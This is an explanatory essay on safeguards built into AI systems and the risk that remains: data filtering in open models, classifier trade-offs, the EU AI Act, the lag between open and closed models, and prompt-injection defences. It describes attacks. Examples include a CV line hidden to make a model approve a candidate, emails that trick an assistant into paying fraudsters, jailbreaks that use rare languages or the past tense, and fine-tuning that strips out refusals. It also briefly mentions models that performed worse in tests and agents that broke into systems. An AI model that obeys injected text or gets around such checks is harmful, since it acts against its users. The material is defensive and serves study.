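# AI safeguards built in during development, and the risks that engineering alone cannot remove

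## What safeguards do and why some risk remains

An AI safeguard is any measure that a developer or operator builds into or around an AI system to make harm less likely or less severe. Some safeguards act on the model, the trained program at the centre of the system. For example, a developer can remove dangerous material from the training data or train the model to refuse certain requests. Other safeguards surround the model, such as filters on its inputs and outputs, limits on the tools it can use, and ways for a person to approve or stop its actions. The risk that remains after all these safeguards is called residual risk.

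How much risk remains, and who can reduce it, varies widely across eight cases, most of them from 2025 and 2026: an open model trained without dangerous knowledge, limits on what a deceived agent can do, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 handing risky requests to a weaker model, Waymo's driverless taxis in a San Francisco blackout, human approval in the programming tool Claude Code, ChatGPT's conversations with users in distress, Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model, and OpenAI's halted training. The terms for comparing them come mostly from older branches of engineering.

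### An assistant that can send payments

An office assistant that reads a company's incoming email and can send payments from the company's bank account is an agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions with tools as well as producing text. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) proposes that organisations govern agents by what the agents can do, regardless of which software product supplies the ability. It lists making payments and sending messages in an organisation's name among these abilities. The more of them an agent has, the stricter the controls it needs.

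The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish *Safety aspects* (2014), or Guide 51, for people who write safety standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. For the assistant, the hazard is its ability to move money. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on exposure to the hazard, on whether something goes wrong, and on the chance of avoiding or limiting the damage afterwards. The company can therefore reduce the risk by connecting fewer accounts, preventing more wrong payments, capping the size of each payment, or agreeing with its bank on a way to recall a transfer.

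Wrong payments can have different causes. The assistant may misread an invoice and pay ten times the sum due. A fraudster may hide instructions in an email to make the assistant act against its user, an attack known as prompt injection. Or the payment tool may fail to check who authorised the transfer. Khoo and colleagues sort failures by similar causes, but they use "hazard" for the resulting damage, while Guide 51 uses it for the source of the damage.

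The company can set up a guardrail against such failures, which is a check outside the model's trained behaviour that blocks or changes a request, an answer or an action. One common form is a classifier, a smaller automated system that sorts payments into allowed and not allowed before they leave. The company also needs a fallback for when the assistant cannot or should not continue normally, such as putting the payment in a queue and asking a clerk. Human oversight means the clerk can understand what the assistant is doing, approve or correct it, and stop it. The residual risk includes a forged invoice good enough to pass both the classifier and the clerk.

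Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. By these definitions, a safe product still carries risk. Guide 51 therefore advises against using "safe" as a label, because buyers take it as a promise of no risk, and recommends "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

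### The order of preference

Guide 51 also ranks ways to reduce risk. Designers should begin with inherently safe design, which means changing the product's design or operation to eliminate a hazard or reduce a risk. If that cannot reasonably reduce the risk enough, they should add guards and protective devices and, last, provide information for users.

In the strongest design, the assistant has no connection to the bank. It drafts payments, and a clerk sends them from a separate system. A weaker design keeps the connection but limits payments to suppliers already on file and to, say, £1,000 a day. The guards would be the classifier, a scanner for hidden instructions in email, and an emergency stop. The information would be a warning in the manual and a training session on forged invoices.

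ISO/IEC give this order because protection inherent in a product is likely to keep working, whereas even well-designed guards can fail or people can defeat them, and users may not follow instructions. A daily limit that the bank enforces still applies when a clerk is tired or when someone tries a new kind of attack. A classifier may miss that attack, and a manual helps only a clerk who remembers it. For the same reason, the guide does not let manufacturers substitute information for design or guards.

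Design measures have drawbacks, however. An assistant that cannot make payments saves less work, and clerks who retype account numbers instead will sometimes send money to the wrong place. Guide 51 warns against reducing one risk in a way that creates another that is intolerable.

Machine learning makes the ranking harder to apply. A trained refusal is closer to a guard that may fail than to inherently safe design, even though it is part of the model. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a research review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes how safety training can fail to carry over to unfamiliar inputs (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Researchers have got past this training by writing in a language that was rare in the training data, or by putting a harmful request into the past tense. A system comes closest to Guide 51's preferred step when it lacks an ability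 altogether, because nobody connected the tool or because the knowledge was never in the training data.

The popular word "guardrail" covers all of this without distinction. The University of York's *New white paper* (2024) asks whether the guardrail picture is too simple and looks to safety engineering for more specific ways to control the risks of AI, especially general-purpose AI.

### How the EU AI Act applies the order

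The European Union has written much the same order into law. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. Cuatrecasas' law firm note *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The category also includes systems embedded in products that EU safety law already regulates. An assistant that only pays invoices would probably not count as high-risk, but it probably would if the company also let it rank job applicants.

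The provider of a high-risk system, roughly the company that develops it and puts it on the market, must manage its risks throughout the system's life. Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 9*, the official online text of the provision, requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks through design and development "in as far as technically feasible", and to add mitigation and control measures, where appropriate, for risks it cannot eliminate. The provider must also give deployers, the organisations that use the system, information and, where appropriate, training. The Act goes further than Guide 51 by covering risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety.

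Paragraph 5 adds the condition that the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". It does not specify who makes that judgment or what scale they should use. The provider runs the process, so the task falls to it first. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, a legal analysis, connects the phrase to proportionality and to the principle "as low as reasonably practicable", under which an operator keeps reducing a risk until further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. This method is usable, but it does not give a number for acceptable risk, and the people who avoid the cost of further reduction may not bear the remaining risk.

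Paragraph 3 limits Article 9 to risks that development, design or adequate technical information can reasonably reduce or remove. Suppose that most employers in a city buy the same applicant-ranking system, and the same people fail to get an interview anywhere. The provider can correct errors in the ranking, but it cannot settle through design how many employers should rely on it. The risk from this shared reliance therefore arguably falls outside Article 9, however serious it is.

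The Act relies on human oversight to address risks that persist after its other requirements are met. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar control. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and migration.

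The provider must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point to an uneven division of responsibility between providers and deployers for countering this bias. A more basic difficulty is that a clerk who knows about the bias may still have it. Bengio and colleagues name automation bias and the limited speed of human decisions as the main constraints on oversight. Article 14 therefore has the same weakness as user information, which Guide 51 ranks last, because both depend on people doing their part.

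Neither article binds providers yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. That law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows that the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in regulated products. The Commission's consolidated text shows no amendment to Article 9 or Article 14.

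### False positives and false negatives

Any safeguard that sorts requests or actions can block a harmless one (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a false negative).

Suppose the assistant prepares 10,000 payments a month, ten of which would go to fraudsters (the numbers are invented). The classifier gives every payment a suspicion score and blocks those above a threshold. With a high threshold, it stops seven of the ten frauds but also blocks one honest payment in 200, or about 50. If the company lowers the threshold to reduce its losses, the classifier stops nine frauds but blocks one honest payment in 20, or about 500. As long as some honest payments score higher than some fraudulent ones, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Reducing both requires a better classifier or better information, such as a reliable list of suppliers' account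 numbers.

The best threshold depends on what each error costs. Let *p* be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, *L* the loss if it goes through, and *D* the cost of delaying an honest one. Blocking costs less when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*D*, or equivalently when *p* > *D*/(*L* + *D*). With a loss of £20,000 and a delay cost of £50, the company should block any payment with more than about a 0.25% chance of being fraudulent, even if that means delaying hundreds of honest payments for each fraud it catches.

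At the lower threshold in the example, fewer than 2% of the blocked payments are frauds, so a clerk who checks them releases harmless payments all day and may start to release everything. The formula also needs a figure for the harm each error does. A finance department can estimate the cost of a delayed invoice, but there is no figure that everyone accepts for a blocked medical question or for help given to someone building a weapon.

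### What technical safeguards achieve

Bengio and colleagues consider technical safeguards useful and improving, but unable to reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts. They rate filters on inputs and outputs as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, though filters need extra computing power and some attacks defeat them. Sandboxing, which stops an agent from acting directly on the outside world, limits harm effectively but rules out some of the tasks people want agents for. Attempts to make a trained model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge are often fragile.

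Safeguards work better against accidents than against deliberate attacks. In one exercise that Bengio and colleagues cite, participants produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Developers' own figures for major models released between May 2024 and August 2025 show prompt injection succeeding less often over time, but still at a relatively high rate. Those figures allow the attacker ten attempts, which a fraudster could easily make by emailing the office assistant ten times. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

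The usual response is defence in depth, which means using several layers of safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. If two independent layers each miss 10% of attacks, together they miss 1%. If the same trick defeats both, they may miss close to 10%, so the second adds almost nothing. Two classifiers trained on similar examples could easily miss the same attacks, which is much less likely with a classifier and a bank limit.

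The evidence for all of these judgements is limited. Bengio and colleagues found little data on how safeguards perform across the many real uses of general-purpose AI, and large differences in how much developers disclose. The attack figures come from the companies whose products they describe and end in August 2025, before the newest models in the eight cases existed. They are better evidence that safeguards have improved than of how much risk remains in a particular product.

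### Why a risk can outlast engineering

A risk can remain after the engineers have done their work for any of four reasons: no known method is guaranteed to prevent it, the system lacks the deciding fact, people disagree about what is acceptable, or the outcome depends on what others do. Research may produce a method that gives a guarantee, but the other three problems would remain even with a much better model.

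In mature safety-critical industries, systems often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds. Bengio and colleagues note that computer scientists cannot yet give comparable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. Developers train models to resist known attacks, but unknown attacks may still succeed. Tests before release miss failures that appear only in use, and some models have performed worse in tests than in other settings. Mathematical proofs of safety exist for some properties, but they assume that conditions in use match conditions in testing, and they do not yet scale to large models. These limits may not be permanent, and experts disagree about how far methods for proving safety or interpreting a model's internal workings will eventually advance.

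Safeguards can also fail because the system lacks a fact it needs. Suppose an assistant receives an email from a regular supplier with a new bank account number. It should pay if the supplier has changed banks, but not if a fraudster has taken over the supplier's mailbox. The two emails can be identical, so even a more intelligent assistant couldn't tell them apart from the text alone, though a phone call to the supplier would settle the question. Bengio and colleagues give the example of someone asking about weaknesses in a country's defences against biological attack, where the same answer is equally useful to a student and an attacker. Engineers can sometimes connect a system to the missing fact, but someone outside the system has to hold that fact and vouch for it.

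People may also agree on the facts and still disagree about what to do. The finance director wants few frauds, while a small supplier with wages to pay on Friday wants no delays, and no threshold gives both of them what they want. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers can make a model refuse controversial requests, follow the median opinion of some group, or adapt to each user, but that no system can match everyone's preferences equally. Specialists disagree too. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 3,555 papers from AI ethics, which has long dealt with injustice and tangible harms, and AI safety, which mostly tries to anticipate risks from growing capabilities. They used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field, and classified 95.4% as disengaged. The two fields share concerns about transparency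 and weak governance, but they differ on which risks deserve attention first. Evidence can inform that dispute, but somebody with the authority to decide still has to settle it.

Finally, a developer controls only its own conduct. If the assistant's maker delays a release for three months of extra testing and a less careful competitor sells a similar product in the meantime, the maker loses customers and the companies that switch are no safer. Bengio and colleagues describe this pressure as a market failure, made worse because much of the harm falls on third parties. They also expect some risks to arise only when AI systems interact with institutions and other technologies, which no single developer controls.

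## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of an open model

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers it learns in training, and then run the model on their own computers and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets customers use the model through an online service, so it can filter requests, watch for misuse, ban users, and repair a safeguard that someone has got past. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that a developer permanently loses all of these options once it releases the weights.

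People who run their own copy decide whether a classifier checks their requests. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of text) can remove them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier techniques for making refusals harder to remove consistently failed within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights. Users can also weaken a model's protections by accident. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in joint guidance that adapting or compressing a model can do this without affecting its performance (summarised in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, 2026).

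The remaining option is to eliminate the hazard, which safety engineers prefer anyway. If a model never learned how to do something dangerous, a user who removes its refusals gains much less.

### How the researchers filtered the training data

O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford tried this with knowledge related to biological threats. A modern training set has hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, so they built a filter with two stages. In the first stage, they used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of those terms. More than 90% of the documents contained fewer than two and went straight into training. In the second stage, a small classifier separated the worrying documents from harmless ones, such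 as advice to cover your cough to avoid spreading pathogens. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model.

The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The baseline model was trained on unfiltered data. For the "strong filter" model, they skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of documents from the main phase of training and 9.36% from a shorter final phase. For the "weak filter" model, they did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase they used the classifier to keep flagged documents that it rated harmless, and removed 4.96%. Both filters discarded a lot of ordinary science because the team preferred losing harmless documents to keeping dangerous ones.

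The researchers also compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard that alters a model after training so that its internal processing becomes scrambled when it encounters the target subject. Earlier comparisons had found circuit breaking to be the most tamper-resistant method then available.

The team tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology related to threats but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on this test, compared with an expected 25% for random guessing, so the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version that presents each answer separately and scores how probable the model rates it, so the model cannot compare the options.

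### How much retraining the filtered models withstood

On the harder version, the filtered models scored about the same as random guessing. On the ordinary multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the baseline but higher than the models with circuit breaking. The team found no loss of ability outside biology on standard tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

The differences grew when the team tampered with the models. The filtered models resisted throughout 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subject. The team estimates that this is more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. The team also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, much as a company might innocently fine-tune a model on its own documents. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the threat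 questions did not rise. The filtered models were the most resistant in every tampering test except one, which used the multiple-choice questions while the team interfered directly with the models' internal states. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) have since published the study, with the same main figures, at ICLR, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference.

Ten thousand steps is more than earlier safeguards withstood, but it is still a modest amount of training. The 305 million tokens amount to about one part in 1,800 of the original training data, and each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could cheaply run thousands more. They expect good training text to be scarcer than computing power, since WMDP's developers reported spending over $200,000 on its datasets and tests. Collecting such text is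 a plausible obstacle for a lone amateur but a much smaller one for a state. Nobody has yet measured how the effort of collecting it relates to the damage it can do. The team also cautions that other attacks would probably recover more of the missing knowledge than theirs did.

### Knowledge that arrives in the prompt

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer using a particular scientific abstract. When they put the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, and the combination gave the best overall protection against the attacks. However, no model withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

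How much this matters depends on what the model adds. As the team points out, someone who can find the right passage with a search tool can also read it without the model. A model adds more when it can combine many passages, explain them to a beginner and work out why an experiment failed. Filtering probably leaves those general skills in place. They are stronger in today's leading models than in the team's small ones, which weren't trained as chatbots or agents.

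Filtering also seems to work much better on knowledge than on behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien's team suspects that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so filtering them out removes the facts, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive or to attempt a harmful task. If so, a developer can use filtering to make a model unable to answer certain questions, but still has to train it to decline others.

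### Later tests, and what the large laboratories disclose

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Removing individual tokens from the training data reduced medical ability as much as removing whole documents did, and it harmed other abilities less. Filtering worked better on larger models. For the largest, they estimate that it took 7,000 times as much computing power to reach the same level of medical ability. This is encouraging, because a safeguard that weakened as models grew would soon be useless, but their largest model had only about 1.8 billion parameters.

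Suppressing a subject during training may add to the effect of leaving it out. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered text and periodically adjusted the weights to make the models worse at predicting medical text. Bringing their one-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one took over 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone. O'Brien's team had instead combined filtering with training on deliberately false documents about biological threats. They found no convincing benefit, and in some cases the added training raised the models' scores.

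The problem extends beyond chatbots to open models that work directly on proteins or genomes. Some developers already filter the training data for these models. The makers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the makers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out many viral proteins. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) warned that such models might still encode the missing knowledge, because nobody had tried even simple methods of looking for it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that fine-tuning Evo 2 on the excluded viral genomes can improve some abilities that serve both research and misuse, though nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have done. In its review of earlier work, the same paper says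 that nobody has yet tested how well filtering resists tampering in biological models, or how that resistance changes with model size.

The large laboratories have published less. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. They reported that this reduced accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33% relative to random guessing and preserved useful abilities. The percentage applies only to accuracy above the level of guessing, so on a four-choice test, where guessing scores 25%, a fall from 34% to 31% would count as a reduction of one third.

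OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity text from the training data of gpt-oss, the open model it released in August 2025, according to model documentation quoted by Fortune (2025). Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told the magazine that the large companies can afford this kind of work but hide the details because of competition and copyright concerns. For *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers deliberately retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The retrained model still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of biological risk. The test accounts for retraining, which most safety tests leave out, but OpenAI chose both the attack and the standard of comparison.

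### What filtering costs medicine and defence

A filter removes a document for every future user, including doctors and vaccine researchers. WMDP-Bio contains questions about viral vectors, the modified viruses that carry genes into patients' cells in gene therapy. A model that cannot answer them is safer by this measure but less useful to a gene therapist. The finding in *Deep Ignorance* that filtering did no general damage applies to subjects outside biology. When O'Brien and colleagues tested harmless biology, they excluded virology and medical genetics because these overlapped too much with the knowledge they were trying to remove, so their results give little evidence of how much a virologist would lose.

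Even with perfect labels, it is hard to decide how much data to remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an experiment on removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. A weak filter dropped only the articles labelled as biology, while a strict one also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science, which contain much of the same knowledge. Another method steered what the model learned from biology articles into a designated set of parameters that a developer can later remove. It balanced removing biology against keeping other knowledge better than filtering did, and it coped better with mislabelled articles. In principle, a developer could give vetted scientists the complete model and publish the version without those parameters.

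Governments want this knowledge both to spread and to stay contained. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which has £100 million of public money, is meant to speed up the discovery of medicines and vaccines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra hopes that AI will find biological patterns people have missed and so lead to cures for cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

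A filtered model can still use text supplied to it, which partly makes up for the knowledge it lacks. A hospital can give the model its own medical literature, and O'Brien's team suggests that the provider of a closed model could connect a database of sensitive biology for trusted users only. Anthropic uses a related arrangement for Claude Fable 5, with classifiers and verified access for biologists. But once a model's weights are public, nobody can check who is supplying the text.

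Cybersecurity is probably a poor fit for filtering. Finding a flaw in a program draws on general programming ability, which a model learns from a very large share of its training data, and programmers need to understand flaws to fix them. If filtering works best on precise facts found in a few documents, as O'Brien's team suspects, a developer could not remove much cyber ability without making the model worse at writing software.

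### When another developer releases a similar model

A developer that accepts all these drawbacks still controls only its own model. If two open models are equally capable and only one lacks the dangerous knowledge, anyone who wants that knowledge will download the other. The careful developer has avoided adding to the risk, but the other model is as dangerous as before. The overall risk falls only if most developers of capable open models also leave the knowledge out.

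A closed model's safeguards face the same problem after a delay. Measurements of the delay differ by subject and method:

| Estimate | Abilities compared | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models released January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

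The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. AISI tested the model on 70 short cyber tasks, and it performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months before it. On simulated company networks, where a model must plan and carry out a long attack by itself, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out just under seven months before it. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and they lack the active defenders of a well-protected company.

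The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open model and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not clearly better. That date was on average four months earlier, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher. The real lag may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed laboratories do not always release their best models.

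American evaluators describe the same models less favourably. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 "still significantly less capable" on cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that a later joint test by CAISI and AISI put Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the American leaders. These findings are compatible with a lag of a few months, because AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A model could match the best of February and still be far behind the best of June. AISI says its figures do not predict whether open models will repeat that jump. Epoch's October estimate, for the newer GLM-5.3, suggests that the gap may have stopped narrowing, although Epoch and AISI use different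 tests.

The lag between closed and open models limits how long a closed model's safeguards can keep an ability from attackers. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and its safeguards could deny attackers its level of skill on AISI's short tasks for about four months, until GLM-5.2 reached a similar level. Safeguards hardly hindered AISI's tests of the open models, which were also cheaper to run. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. Closed models' safeguards still matter, because each new closed model brings abilities that no open model has yet. But if open developers keep catching up, those safeguards will keep each new set of abilities from attackers for only a few months. AISI warns against extending its cyber results to other subjects, so the equivalent period for biology could be longer or shorter.

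### Using the delay, and the case for open release

AISI calls the lag a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare before others get similar abilities without the safeguards. If an organisation starts preparing when the closed model is released and needs longer than the lag, it is exposed for the difference. A hospital that needs nine months to replace an old computer system would be exposed for five months with a lag of four, and for two months with a lag of seven. A safeguard that lengthens the lag by three months is therefore worth having, but the hospital also has to start work as soon as the closed model is released.

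Some defences have to become faster whatever the lag. In a study that Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The browser's maker can reduce this risk by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

Open release also has benefits that would be lost if weights stayed closed. Users can run an open model without sending data to its developer, adapt it to their own work, and rely on it without fear that the provider will change or withdraw it. Researchers need access to weights for some kinds of safety work, which is why O'Brien's team published its own models. Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in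 July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both can be right, since Hugging Face has engineers who can deploy a new model during an attack and most hospitals do not.

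The White House's voluntary framework provides for reviews of certain closed models for cyber risk, but The Next Web reports that it does not so far cover open models, whose developers cannot correct a mistake after release. For biology, some of the most useful measures lie outside the model, since a DNA supplier can refuse a suspicious order without knowing which model, if any, the customer used. Hindustan Times notes that RAND recommends several layers of defence, including screening orders for the materials a weapon would require. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* reports that the United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA.

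## Limiting what a deceived agent can do

A developer can leave knowledge of pathogens out of a model, but not an ability that customers are paying for. An email assistant, for example, has to read messages from strangers, some of whom will try to control it through what they write. Since this hazard can't be removed, the next step in Guide 51's order is to limit the harm it can do.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives a harmless example of prompt injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). A recruiter's software tells a language model to score whether a CV meets a job's requirements, then adds the text of each candidate's CV. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. If the model follows that line, the candidate has given an order to a system that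 only the recruiter should control.

This candidate gains an interview at most. But David C warns that when a model can use tools, developers should assume that a successful attacker can do anything those tools allow.

### Why language models are open to it

Security specialists often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is a language for giving databases commands. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a web form that asks for something like a name, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the programmer's command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text as a command.

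Language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data. When a recruiter gives a model an instruction and a candidate's CV, both reach it as one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts what comes next. Developers can mark where the CV begins and train the model to ignore instructions inside it. This makes the model less likely to follow those instructions, but nothing in the model prevents it from doing so.

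For this reason, David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a security term for a component that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". He advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, to distrust products that claim to stop them, and not to use a language model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. A company that could not survive one large fraudulent payment should not let an email assistant make payments.

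His argument is a judgement about how current models work, and he does not prove that a better design is impossible. OpenAI agrees with much of it. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, quotes the company as saying that prompt injection, like online scams, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". OpenAI does expect that a sufficiently intelligent model could resist manipulation better than a person can. That would be an improvement, but companies also limit what their employees can do, because people fall for scams too.

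### Training the model and filtering its inputs

OpenAI uses an automated attacker to train Atlas, its browser with a built-in agent. Nolan reports that the company rewarded the attacker for finding ways to mislead the agent in simulation, and that the attacker found strategies OpenAI's human testers had missed. The company then trains the agent to resist those strategies.

Training a model on more attacks does not necessarily make it better at resisting new ones. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two automated attack tools against the same small model. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained the model separately on each collection, then tried three new attacks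 on 40 tasks where the original model was known to be weak. The most successful new attack hijacked 19 tasks after training on the larger collection and 11 after training on the smaller one. Three of the four setups showed the same pattern. The researchers suspect that the larger collection mostly repeated a few techniques in different words.

The team then rewarded the attack tool for finding new techniques and trained agents to check whether each action served the user's request. Ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks. Attackers who revised their text over about 250 tries still exploited up to 10% of the 40 weak spots. The two tests used different tasks, so persistence may not explain the whole difference, but a low success rate for ready-made attacks does not show that an agent can resist persistent ones.

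*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks. In almost every scenario, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer also gave the user no hint of it. AISI and the AI companies sponsored the competition. Participants knew more about the agent's task than most real attackers would, so the rates don't estimate how often attacks succeed in ordinary use.

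Before text reaches the model, a classifier can check it for hidden instructions and remove the document or raise an alarm. OpenAI finds that such filters usually miss fully developed attacks, which increasingly resemble the persuasion that human fraudsters use. Recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the context needed to check it. A filter can also stop the user's own work. In the Waterloo team's tests, a filter called PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than their retrained agent did, but under one type of attack the agent it protected finished only 16% of users' tasks, because the filter discarded any email or document it flagged, including the information the user needed.

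In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025), the programmer who named prompt injection, objects to relying on either method. He argues that detecting 99% of attacks is a failing grade in application security because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. A filter can still be useful as one of several layers of defence.

### Giving the agent less power

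Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the access it needs for its task. For language models, David C recommends a simple version in which a model's privileges drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. A company's assistant reading mail from strangers would then have no more access than the company would give a stranger. It could summarise a message and draft a reply, but it could not open the payroll file or send money, even if the message had completely deceived it.

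OpenAI makes the same point by comparing an agent with a customer-service employee who can give refunds. Some customers will lie to get one. The employer trains the employee to spot them, but its refund system also caps how much any employee can give away.

Few agents on the market are this restricted. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) summarises an assessment of 100 agents, 98% of which could do all three of the following: read private data, take in untrusted content and act on the outside world. Removing any one of these abilities would prevent an attacker from using a hostile document to steal private data. The assessors also found that 38% of the agents complete irreversible actions before monitoring could plausibly respond, and that 83% of vendors' claimed defences have no independent verification.

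Developers combine these abilities because useful work often needs all of them. An assistant that answers customers' questions about their orders has to read each message, look up the order and send a reply. In the Atlas browser's "logged out mode", the agent works without the user's passwords, so it can compare hotels but cannot change a booking in the user's account. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that developers should rely less on the model and more on methods from computer security, such as least privilege and tracking where information flows. It predicts that these methods will eliminate a large fraction of attacks once researchers have solved several open problems in applying them to agents.

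### Sources, sinks and Safe Url

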